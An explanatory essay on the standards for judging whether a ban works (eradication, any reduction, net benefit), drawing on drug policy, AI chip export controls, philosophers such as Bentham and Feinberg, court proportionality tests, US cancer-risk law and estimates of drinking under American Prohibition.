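# What counts as success for a ban: ending an activity, reducing it, or reducing it at an acceptable cost

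## What does it mean to say that a ban works?

A ban is a rule that forbids an activity. Some bans are absolute, while others exempt anyone who meets a condition, such as holding a licence. Governments ban heroin, ivory and lawn mowers without a safety switch. They have also begun to write bans for artificial intelligence (AI), such as bans on selling advanced chips to certain countries or on particular uses of AI. Some campaigners want to ban building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. People usually argue over whether such bans work, and they often apply different tests. For some, a ban works only if the activity ends. For others, it works if there is less of the activity than there would have been without the ban. Others also require that the reduction be worth the expense and harm the ban causes.

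Two writers largely agree on the effects of the American controls on exporting AI chips to China but disagree about whether the controls work. The United States forbids the sale to China of its best AI chips, which supply the processing power for training and running AI systems. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) grants that the controls have created friction, delayed Chinese projects and pushed companies onto less capable technology. Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with some corporate funding, still judges the policy a failure because "delays are not the same as strategic success". Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes much the same effects, with Chinese developers making do with inferior hardware or renting chips abroad, but treats them as "direct evidence" that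 the controls impose the friction their designers wanted.

Part of this disagreement is factual. Castro holds that the controls convinced China to build its own chip industry. According to the Asia Society essay, however, Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014, and its substitutes are still expensive and scarce. Better data could narrow that disagreement, but whether a delay counts as success depends on the aim of the controls, which Washington has not made clear. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, found it unresolved whether the controls should cap China's capability, slow its advance or merely shape the conditions of its development. A delay is itself a success if the aim is to slow China down, but if the aim is a lasting American lead, the value of a delay depends on what the United States does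 with the time.

### Three standards

Under the eradication standard, a ban succeeds only if the banned activity stops or nearly stops. American politicians invoked this standard when they promised a "Drug Free America". In *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, Caulkins and Reuter (1997) considered that goal no more feasible than a crime-free America. They also objected that it does not help an official choose among three proposals when none of them can achieve it.

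Under the any-reduction standard, a ban succeeds if there is less of the activity, or less of its harm, than there would have been without the ban. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) took this view of the chip controls when it wrote that well-targeted controls "need not be perfect". This standard is easy to meet, because a ban that stops one act in a thousand passes, regardless of its expense or side effects.

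Under the net-benefit standard, a ban succeeds if the harm it prevents outweighs all its costs, including the harms it creates and the benefits people forgo. Caulkins and Reuter came close to this standard when they recommended that drug policy minimise the total harm from the production, distribution, consumption and control of drugs. Including control means that the damage from arrests and prisons counts as well as the damage from drugs, but their total omits whatever people gain from using drugs. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, counts the loss of those benefits against prohibition, arguing that most people who try intoxicants come to no obvious harm.

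A ban with a net benefit has prevented some harm, so it also meets the any-reduction standard, even if it hasn't ended the activity. Ending an activity doesn't guarantee a net benefit, since the expense to the government can outweigh the good it does. Official goals sometimes blur these differences. In 1998, UN members committed to "eliminating or reducing significantly" the illicit growing of coca, cannabis and opium poppy within ten years. A large reduction that left some crops growing would meet the second of those standards but not the first.

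The any-reduction and net-benefit standards both compare what happened under a ban with what would have happened without it, rather than with what happened before it. If an activity was about to triple and a ban held it to a doubling, the ban reduced the activity even though there is more of it than before. UNODC's *Making drug control 'fit for purpose'* (2008), a report by the head of the UN's drugs and crime office, made a similar argument. Fewer than 5 percent of the world's adults used illicit drugs in a given year, against about 30 percent for tobacco, and the report suggested that drug use might have reached similar levels without international control. That is a conjecture, since nobody has observed the world without drug control.

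The chip dispute also depends on conjecture. Both sides fear Chinese competition but disagree about which policy would strengthen it. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American lawmakers that banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written in January that China would build that industry in any case and that selling it chips would only give it a boost in the meantime. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) sets out both positions.

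Ban-created harm is harm that exists only because the activity is illegal, such as black-market violence, imprisonment, or poisoning by an adulterant that a regulated producer would not have used. Displacement is the movement of the activity to another place, product, supplier or method in response to a ban. Drug researchers use the term "balloon effect" when suppressing production in one country increases it in another, though UNODC noted that total production may still fall. Similarly, a Chinese company that cannot import a chip because of export controls can rent remote access to one in a foreign data centre, which Tang and Tran call a path of least resistance.

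### A worked example

Suppose that without a ban, people would commit 1,000 acts a year, each doing 10 units of harm, for a total of 10,000. The government bans the activity, and 400 acts remain. Because people now commit them in secret and without safeguards, each does 15 units of harm, for a total of 6,000. Enforcement and the other harms the ban creates add 3,000. The 600 acts the ban prevents would each have given somebody 2 units of benefit, so 1,200 units of benefit are lost.

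| | No ban | Ban, 15 units of harm per act | Ban, 14 units of harm per act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Harm from the acts | 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,600 |
| Enforcement and ban-created harm | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Forgone benefits | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,200 | 9,800 |

At 15 units of harm per act, the ban fails the eradication standard because 400 acts continue. It passes the any-reduction standard because acts fall by 60 percent and the harm from them falls by 40 percent. It narrowly fails the net-benefit standard because it prevents 4,000 units of harm but adds 4,200 of its own, raising the total from 10,000 to 10,200.

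If each remaining act does 14 units of harm instead of 15, the total falls to 9,800 and the ban passes the net-benefit standard, while the other two verdicts stay the same. The break-even point is 14.5 units. Few real estimates of harm are precise enough to tell 14 from 15, so two competent analysts could report opposite results under the net-benefit standard without either making a mistake. The rise in harm per act from 10 units to 15 is also a harm created by the ban, but the 6,000 already includes it, so an analyst who added it to the 3,000 as well would count it twice.

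### Choices that the standards leave open

Even after choosing a standard, someone has to decide what to measure, and the same hypothetical ban can pass or fail depending on that decision.

A ban can aim to reduce an activity or the harm it causes. In drug policy, use reduction means less of the activity, and harm reduction means less total damage from the activity and its control. A ban can achieve the first without the second. If each of the 400 remaining acts did more than 25 units of harm, the acts would do more damage in total than before, even though the ban had cut their number by more than half. "Less use" is also ambiguous. Caulkins and Reuter distinguished the number of users, the quantity they consume and the money they spend, and showed that a different policy does best on each measure. An agency that counts users will concentrate on light users, who give up most easily, while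 one that counts kilograms will treat heavy users, who consume the most.

The period matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 units in the example were a one-off expense of setting up the enforcement agency. The ban then fails the net-benefit standard in its first year, with a total of 10,200, but passes in its second, with 9,200, and over both years together. Real disputes also depend on the period chosen. UNODC compared opium production in 2007 with production a century earlier, found it some 70 percent lower and called this a major success. TNI, the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, used UNODC's figures for 1998 to 2007, found that illicit production had doubled and called the decade a failure. TNI also rejected the century-long comparison as bad history, while UNODC conceded that governments had missed the 1998 goal. Both comparisons set one year against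 another, not against what would have happened without drug control, so neither shows how drug control affected production.

A ban's measured effect also depends on the territory counted, because the activity may move elsewhere. If 300 of the 600 missing acts moved across the border, the government that passed the ban can truthfully report a fall of 60 percent, but the worldwide fall is only 30 percent. If all 600 moved, the ban would meet the any-reduction standard at home and achieve nothing worldwide. If the last 400 acts moved too, it could even meet the eradication standard at home.

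The result also depends on whose gains and losses count. The 1,200 units of forgone benefit in the example belong to people who wanted to do the banned thing. An analyst who thinks that would-be lawbreakers have no claim on public policy will exclude this benefit, which lowers the total from 10,200 to 9,000, well inside the pass mark. Caulkins and Reuter thought most people would leave out the benefits of drug use, while a strict utilitarian would include them. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, said that researchers can judge whether a policy achieves a specified goal but have no special authority on which effects are good or bad. Caulkins lists "prohibitions almost always fail" among the myths of the subject, but he also calls it a value judgment whether the pros of any particular prohibition outweigh its cons.

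### Kinds of rule that forbid

Few AI rules are bans in the everyday sense, but many are prohibition-style regulation, which forbids an activity outright or forbids it unless someone meets a condition. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2016) place American regulation on a spectrum from exempt activities, which need no permission, to prohibited activities, which no agency may permit. Permits fill the space between, and Biber and Ruhl define a permit as permission to do something that the law would otherwise prohibit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules outside the United States and China, found that 90 percent of the European Union's prohibitions could be classed as conditional.

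An outright ban forbids an activity for everyone it covers. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one for AI, in which states would prohibit training any model with more than a set amount of compute. People could still run existing models.

A licensing requirement bans an activity for everyone who does not hold a licence. In Caulkins's account, a barber who cuts hair for money without a required licence is taking part in an illegal market, even if the haircut is harmless.

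If a test is required, a model may not be released until it passes. The test can err by passing a dangerous model (a miss) or failing a safe one (a false alarm).

An export control forbids the shipment of goods to certain destinations unless the government grants a licence, so how much it forbids depends on how officials treat applications. In January 2026 the United States moved the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though not the company's best, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. Exporters still needed a licence, but under what had been a near-total ban, they now had a better chance of getting one.

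Many of these rules apply only to frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone and sets no fixed threshold, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. A rule based on that definition covers different models from one year to the next, which makes it harder to measure how much of the same activity remains. A rule can instead be based on compute. Analysts often measure a stock of compute in H100-equivalents (multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip) and the compute used to train a model in floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A compute limit is easier to state, but it becomes less effective if researchers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The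 plan in *The Closing Window* would restrict such research for that reason.

A single breach may be enough to defeat a ban on releasing a dangerous model's weights, unlike a ban on many small acts. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that others can then reuse, modify or adapt the model. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them.

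## Which standard have philosophers and courts asked bans to meet?

Philosophers and judges have rarely required a ban to end the activity it forbids. More often they ask whether it prevents any harm, and whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Many also ask whether a milder measure would have worked as well, a question none of the three standards covers. The net-benefit standard compares a ban only with having no ban, so a ban can pass even when a warning label would have achieved the same result while causing a tenth of the harm.

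### Bentham's four cases

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, published a list of reasons not to punish. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of his book on morals and legislation, he started from the premise that all punishment is an evil, which a state may inflict only to prevent a greater one. Punishment is therefore groundless if the act does no harm on the whole, for instance because the person it affects freely consented. It is inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm, and unprofitable if it would produce more harm than it prevents. It is needless if the harm would stop by itself or if a less harmful measure would stop it, for instance when instruction would work as well as fear.

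When people say that a ban "doesn't work", they run together two failures that Bentham kept separate. A punishment is "inefficacious" if it prevents nothing, in which case it fails the any-reduction standard. It is "unprofitable" if it causes more harm than it prevents, which can be true even if it deters thousands of people. Proof that the number of acts fell would therefore rebut only the charge of inefficacy. The ban in the earlier worked example prevented most of the acts but slightly raised the total harm, so Bentham would have called it unprofitable but not inefficacious.

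Bentham's examples of inefficacy are narrower than the modern complaint. Most involve people whom the threat could not influence, such as infants, people who could not have known about the law, and people facing a danger worse than the penalty. These obstacles can arise with any kind of act. When Bentham objected to punishing a whole kind of act, such as drunkenness, he usually objected to the cost.

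He divided that cost into four parts. The first, the evil of coercion, falls on people who obey the law and give up something they wanted to do, so it corresponds to the forgone benefits in the worked example. The second is apprehension, offenders' fear of being punished, and the third is "sufferance", what they suffer once punishment begins. The fourth is the suffering of their families and others connected with them. A punishment that is normally worthwhile can also become unprofitable in some circumstances, for example if an unusually large number of people have broken the law at once.

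In a later chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham rejected the eradication standard for laws against conduct that mainly harms the person who engages in it. A legislator, he wrote, "must never expect to produce a perfect compliance". He argued that no torture could eliminate drunkenness, for example, and that the punishments would do a thousand times more harm than the drinking before the legislator made any progress worth mentioning. The figure is rhetorical, but Bentham explained how the harm would arise. Officials could gather evidence of private vice only by spreading dismay through every family. If detection is rare, the state must make the penalty harsher to deter anyone, and if offenders ignore the risk of detection, harsher penalties achieve nothing. The public then suffers from both the offence and the punishment. Bentham still favoured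 a slight censure in notorious cases, which he thought could do some good with little harm.

### Mill, Feinberg and the harm principle

Later philosophers asked what a legislature may forbid. John Stuart Mill answered in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, which is now known as the harm principle. Edwards (2015) points out in *Harm Principles* that Mill's wording concerns the purpose of a law. A ban meant to prevent harm would satisfy it even if the ban prevented none.

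In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a criminal law always has a good reason in its favor if it would probably be effective in "preventing (eliminating, reducing) harm to persons other than the actor". He added the condition that no other means would be equally effective at no greater cost to other values.

Feinberg's wording is close to the any-reduction standard. In his parenthesis, he counts reducing harm as a form of preventing it, so a ban need not end anything. But it must reduce harm, not just the number of acts. His condition about other means resembles Bentham's needless case but is slightly stricter, because an equally effective and equally burdensome alternative is enough to remove the reason for the ban.

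Under Feinberg's formula, preventing harm is a good reason for a ban, but other reasons may outweigh it. The formula does not compare the harm a law prevents with the harm it causes. Feinberg offered only guidelines for that weighing, and Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, quotes his conclusion that legislators must compare conflicting interests using their "own fallible judgment". Harcourt argued that this gap had made the principle almost useless in practice. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut down their liquor shops and bars, and the mayor defended the campaign by citing home values and quality of life. At the same time, opponents of drug prohibition were citing the harms of the drug war. When both sides can point to real harm, they disagree about which harm is greater, and the harm principle provides no way to compare them.

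Edwards tried to repair the principle by adding two conditions. Without them, a ban would need only to prevent some harm, so a government could forbid picking daisies because that would spare a few people back injuries and allergic reactions. Under the alternative means condition, lawmakers must compare criminalisation with every other way of preventing the harm, and must not criminalise if another way is morally better overall. Under the proportionality condition, they must also compare criminalisation with doing nothing, because even the least bad remedy can be worse than the harm it addresses.

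For Edwards, judging proportionality takes more than subtracting the harm a ban causes from the harm it prevents. Suppose a ban would prevent a large harm and cause a somewhat smaller one, with equal probability. Officials would inflict some of the smaller harm deliberately, by punishing people, whereas they would only have allowed the larger one. If inflicting harm is worse than allowing it, the ban may be disproportionate even though it reduces total harm. Weighting harms differently can also favour a ban, since some philosophers give less weight to harm that falls on people who are morally liable to suffer it. A strict utilitarian would reject both adjustments and count every unit of harm equally. The arithmetic in the worked example follows the utilitarian view, so not everyone who believes that a ban's benefits should justify its costs would accept it.

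### Stigler and the price of compliance

Bentham's four costs of punishment leave out the expense of catching offenders. The economist George Stigler made that expense central to *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970. He took the goal of enforcement to be the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford" (Stigler 1974). With enough police, a government could identify almost every speeding car, but few people would want to pay for that.

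Stigler argued that harsher penalties can replace police only to a limited extent, because penalties must also rise with the seriousness of the offence. As a first approximation, an offender is deterred by the probability of conviction multiplied by the penalty, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. A government could apparently raise the fine and dismiss most of its investigators. But if the penalty for stealing $5 is the loss of a hand, a thief may as well steal $5,000. A government also can't save money by convicting people carelessly. Convicting innocent people harms them, and it weakens deterrence because obeying the law no longer protects people from punishment.

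Stigler's rule is to minimise the sum of the damage from offences and the cost of enforcement. The government should keep spending on enforcement until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of damage. Suppose the first million dollars would prevent $5 million of damage, the second $2 million and the third $500,000. The government should stop after two million, even though a third million would reduce offences further. Complete enforcement is right only if preventing the last offence is worth the expense, and Stigler thought societies would approach such spending only for crimes of enormous importance.

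Stigler's example of counterfeiting shows why the comparison must be at the margin. In the 1967 fiscal year, the American public lost about $1.66 million to counterfeit money. Stigler guessed that the Secret Service spent half of its $17 million budget, or $8.5 million, on suppressing counterfeiting. Those totals don't show whether the spending was wasteful, because the losses might have been far larger without the Secret Service. Stigler wanted the agency to ask whether spending another dollar would reduce the losses by a dollar.

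This theory addresses how strictly to enforce a rule, not whether the rule is worth having. But it shows that a ban's enforcement budget can determine whether it passes the net-benefit standard. If the government in the worked example could cut its 3,000 units of enforcement cost and ban-created harm by 300 without losing any deterrence, the total would fall from 10,200 to 9,900, just below the total without a ban, and the ban would pass. Stigler also noted that legislators and juries may deliberately leave a law weakly enforced because the public does not regard ordinary violations as serious. Widespread speeding may therefore reflect what voters want rather than a failure by the police.

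### The proportionality test

Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a law may restrict a right. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy gave an influential account of it in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985; English translation 2002). Once the court accepts that the law has a legitimate aim, it applies the test in three steps.

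Suitability means that the law can help achieve its aim. This is close to the any-reduction standard but easier to meet, because courts usually accept a legislature's reasonable forecast and do not require proof that the problem has shrunk.

Necessity means that no equally effective measure would restrict the right less. Alexy illustrated this with a German ban on sweets that contained cocoa powder but consisted mainly of puffed rice. The government wanted to stop shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate. The ban was suitable because it kept the sweets out of shops, but the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in 1980 because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.

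Proportionality in the strict sense means that the importance of the aim justifies the severity of the restriction. Alexy proposed grading both as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. The basic comparison, before adjustments for the abstract weight of each principle and the reliability of the evidence, is

weight of the right relative to the aim = severity of the restriction ÷ importance of the aim.

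A result above 1 favours the right, and a result below 1 favours the law. Alexy treated compulsory health warnings on tobacco as a light restriction on producers' freedom with a serious reason behind it. This gives 1 ÷ 4, so the warnings are lawful. He classed a total ban on tobacco as a serious restriction. If the reason for the ban is equally serious, the result is 4 ÷ 4, a tie, and Alexy would leave the decision to the legislature.

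| Question | Bentham | Feinberg | Proportionality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ban prevent any harm? | If not, punishment is inefficacious | It must probably be effective | Suitability |
| Would a milder measure do as well? | If so, punishment is needless | No equally effective means at no greater cost | Necessity |
| Is the harm prevented worth the harm caused? | If not, punishment is unprofitable | Left largely to the legislator's judgment | Proportionality in the strict sense |

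The strict step resembles the net-benefit standard, but the judge weighs a right against a public aim rather than adding up every cost, so police salaries, for instance, may never enter the comparison. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that judges have no rational standard for such weighing and so do it arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy's grades are partly a reply to that objection. Judges who use them must state how serious they think each side is, though two judges can still grade the same restriction differently.

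A court can also apply the test without resolving the factual dispute about a ban. In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the country's criminal ban on cannabis without establishing that it kept cannabis use lower than it would otherwise have been. Experts disagreed over whether the ban protected people better than legalisation would, and the court held that the legislature could choose between the competing views while the evidence was inconclusive. It also expected prosecutors generally to drop cases involving small amounts for occasional personal use, since punishing those users could be disproportionate.

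### Cancer risks in American law

American law has applied different standards to substances that cause cancer. The three laws below govern what officials must show before restricting a substance, so the courts were judging forecasts rather than results.

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk or useful the additive. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve a dye, Orange No. 17, arguing that its lifetime cancer risk was at worst one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks.

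The Delaney Clause resembles the eradication standard because it tolerates no added cancer risk from an approved additive, but illegal sales of the additive don't count as a failure of the law. A National Research Council committee warned in 1987 that applying the clause strictly could block new pesticides with tiny cancer risks while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but the rest still applies. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism does not occur in humans. The agency may still approve a medicine that carries a cancer risk if its benefits outweigh its dangers.

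The Supreme Court rejected a zero-risk approach to workplaces in the Benzene case of 1980. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted concentration of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. It assumed that no exposure was safe and chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve. The court struck down the limit. The leading opinion, which four of the nine justices supported at least in part, held that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that OSHA must first find a "significant" risk that the new limit would reduce. For example, it called a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly insignificant and said a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. In 1987 OSHA readopted the limit of one part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

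A significant-risk test is more demanding than the any-reduction standard, since a limit that removes only a trivial risk fails the test. But it is not a net-benefit standard. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of a limit on a toxic substance exceeded its costs, because Congress had already decided that workers' health should come first as long as protection was feasible.

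The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set another standard. It allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control an "unreasonable" risk, but only with the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule under the act to phase out almost all asbestos products. The EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule.

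The EPA had compared costs and benefits, but only for a world with the ban and a world with no further regulation. The court said it should also have estimated the effects of intermediate measures, starting with the least burdensome. In proportionality terms, the agency had mainly failed to show necessity. The court also thought that parts of the ban cost too much. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Finally, the court faulted the agency for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, despite evidence that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths.

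In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now considers cost only when choosing how to address a risk, not when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to comply. Industry and health groups challenged the rule in court. The EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan the following month.

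American asbestos consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, mostly without a general ban. Lawsuits, narrower regulations and fear of the material drove companies away from it. That decline gives some support to the view that the 1989 ban was needless in Bentham's sense, though an earlier end to sales might have prevented some asbestos diseases, which take decades to develop.

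### Should one standard govern all law?

These differences are hard to defend if the only aim is to prevent cancer. The government could not approve a dye with a one-in-19-billion risk, yet it could not restrict a workplace chemical until it found a significant risk, and it could not keep an asbestos ban that would have saved lives. Stigler's theory gives an economic reason for a single standard. The last dollar spent enforcing one law should prevent as much harm as it would elsewhere, because otherwise moving the money would prevent more harm in total. The $60 million a government spends to save one life through a pipe ban might have saved many lives elsewhere.

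One reply is that some laws have aims other than preventing harm. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they did, whether or not punishing them prevents anything. Tomlin (2014), in *Retributivists! The Harm Principle Is Not for You!*, imagines an aged murderer who threatens nobody and whose punishment would deter nobody. A retributivist would still punish the murderer and anyone who helped the murderer escape. Neither punishment prevents harm, so both fail the any-reduction and net-benefit standards if only prevention counts. Tomlin, who is not a committed retributivist, concludes that people must give up either retributivism or the harm principle, but doesn't say which. Anyone who wants a single preventive standard for all law must therefore show that retributivists are wrong. This argument matters for laws against murder but has little bearing on food dye bans,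 since hardly anyone thinks that dye makers deserve punishment regardless of whether their product hurts people.

For ordinary regulation, the better reply is that some standards are much harder to apply than others. Officials can apply the Delaney Clause once they have good evidence from animal tests. Comparing every alternative to an asbestos ban requires far more evidence, much of it uncertain, and the EPA lost in court after working on its rule for ten years. It did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the same part of the act until 2019. Depending on the product, the worse mistake may be a rule that forbids too much, which can waste money and deprive people of useful products, or a demanding comparison, which can leave a dangerous product on sale for decades.

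Someone who accepts the net-benefit standard can therefore support different legal tests for different hazards. A crude rule makes sense if its mistakes do little harm and investigation is expensive, as with a decorative dye that has close substitutes. A full comparison makes more sense for a material with many uses, where an unnecessary ban could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This reasoning may justify applying the Delaney Clause to Orange No. 17, but it counts against extending the clause to pesticides, where refusing a product with a tiny risk could leave farmers using one with a larger risk.

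## How can anyone tell what a ban has reduced?

Governments can estimate how much alcohol people drink from tax and sales records, but the United States lost most of those records when it banned the trade. Under Prohibition, from January 1920 to December 1933, Americans could not legally make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, although drinking stayed legal. As Miron noted in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), price and quantity data are missing for those years, so economists have had to infer how much people drank. Their estimates range from a fall of more than two-thirds to a slight rise.

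### Counting a hidden activity

Asking people is the simplest method, but people who break a law have good reason to lie about it. After the Taliban banned opium poppy in Afghanistan in 2022, UN researchers asked farmers whether they still grew it. In Badakhshan and Balkh provinces, 95 percent said they had stopped, according to KabulNow's *Opium Ban Leaves Afghan Families Without Viable Alternative Incomes, UN Says* (2025). Yet UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), which uses satellite images, found 6,639 hectares of poppy in Badakhshan, nearly twice the area in 2021. A few farmers might have grown all of it, but some of those who said they had stopped may have lied. Similar doubts affect surveys of cocaine users and estimates of how many AI chips smugglers take into China.

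Researchers therefore often use a proxy, something they can count that rises and falls with the hidden activity. For alcohol, the usual proxy is deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, tested this proxy in sixteen countries with legal alcohol, using data from about 1954 to 1995. Countries where people drank more generally had more cirrhosis, with a correlation of 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match). Over time, a 10 percent change in drinking went with a change of roughly 4 to 7 percent in cirrhosis deaths. The link is loose, and cirrhosis also depends on the population's age and on how much people drank in earlier years.

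Even with a perfect proxy, comparing the years before and after a ban can mislead, because the activity may already have been declining or people may have begun to hide it from record keepers. For example, Congress raised alcohol taxes in 1916 and 1917, which may have encouraged people to make their own alcohol, so official figures may exaggerate how far drinking fell just before Prohibition.

A better method compares places that banned the activity at different dates. Suppose cirrhosis deaths fall from 12 to 9 per 100,000 people in a state with a new ban, and from 12 to 10 in a state without one. The fall of 2 in the second state is an estimate of what would have happened in the first without the ban, so the ban's estimated effect is a fall of 1 rather than 3. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if deaths in both states would have changed by the same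 amount without the ban, and if the ban in one state did not affect the other, as it might if people drove across the border to buy whiskey.

### How much less did Americans drink?

Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated drinking under Prohibition from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They based their estimates on the relationship between these figures and recorded drinking in years when alcohol was legal. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to 60 or 70 percent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal and took about another decade to return to its old level.

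By these figures, Prohibition never met the eradication standard, because nearly a third of the drinking continued even at the lowest point. It met the any-reduction standard throughout, assuming that without it Americans would have kept drinking as much as before.

Each proxy has its own faults. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how many officers a city employs and the orders it gives them. Cirrhosis and psychosis mainly reflect heavy drinking, so they may not show a change among light drinkers. Bootleg liquor sometimes contained poisonous wood alcohol, and if doctors recorded those poisonings as deaths from alcoholism, the proxy would have risen without anyone drinking more. The absence of a surge after repeal is also ambiguous. Perhaps Prohibition was no longer restraining many people by 1933, or perhaps they could not afford to drink more during the Great Depression.

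Dills and Miron questioned the baseline that earlier writers had used to measure Prohibition's effect on cirrhosis deaths. These deaths averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people a year during Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the death rate began falling in 1908, fell faster from about 1916 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, the year before national Prohibition began. Earlier writers had compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and concluded that Prohibition cut cirrhosis by almost half, so their estimate included deaths that had already fallen before 1920.

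Bans in individual states might explain the early decline. Thirty-two states adopted one before 1920, but most were rural, and many of their laws were weak. Alabama let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. The steepest falls in cirrhosis came in states that still allowed alcohol, including New York and Pennsylvania. To separate the effect of state bans from everything else, Dills and Miron estimated this equation:

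c(i,t) = α(i) + γ·p(i,t) + ρ·c(i,t−1) + β(t) + ε(i,t)

In this equation, c(i,t) is the cirrhosis death rate in state i in year t. α(i) allows for lasting differences between states, and β(t) allows for anything that affected every state in the same year, such as a war. p(i,t) is 1 if the state had its own ban and 0 otherwise, so γ is the ban's effect in that year. The term with ρ carries over part of the previous year's death rate, because cirrhosis usually develops slowly, and ε(i,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

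The estimated effect of state bans on cirrhosis was small, and its direction depended on the period studied. Cirrhosis was slightly higher under state bans in the data for 1900 to 1919 and 1900 to 1950, and slightly lower in the data for 1900 to 1997. Only the 1900 to 1950 result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it.

That equation cannot isolate the effect of national Prohibition, which began everywhere at once, so β(t) absorbs its effect. Dills and Miron replaced β(t) with measured influences, such as income, alcohol taxes and the age of the population. They also included Britain's cirrhosis death rate, because the temperance movement was changing attitudes to drink there too. In these versions ρ was about 0.87, so about half of a sudden fall in cirrhosis would remain five years later. The fall before 1920 could therefore account for much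 of the low death rate in the 1920s.

Estimates of national Prohibition's effect on cirrhosis deaths ranged from a 20.8 percent increase to a 30.9 percent reduction, depending on the version of the equation. The average was a 12.6 percent reduction, and Dills and Miron settled on a reduction of 10 to 20 percent. Prohibition therefore probably met the any-reduction standard by a modest margin. But the 10 to 20 percent range is much less secure than it looks, because no state escaped national Prohibition and could serve as a comparison.

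The estimate also depends on which date counts as the start of Prohibition. During the First World War, Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918. If these measures caused the sharp fall in cirrhosis between 1917 and 1919, then federal restrictions reduced cirrhosis by far more than 10 to 20 percent. Dills and Miron could not rule this out, but they doubted it because the decline had started earlier and Congress had provided no money for enforcement. The influenza epidemic of 1918 may also have killed many people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

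The two studies are closer than their headline numbers suggest. If a 10 percent change in drinking changes cirrhosis by 4 to 7 percent, a 10 to 20 percent fall in cirrhosis implies that drinking fell by 14 to 43 percent. Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later years, a fall of 30 to 40 percent, is within that range, although they measured it against the level before Prohibition rather than a forecast.

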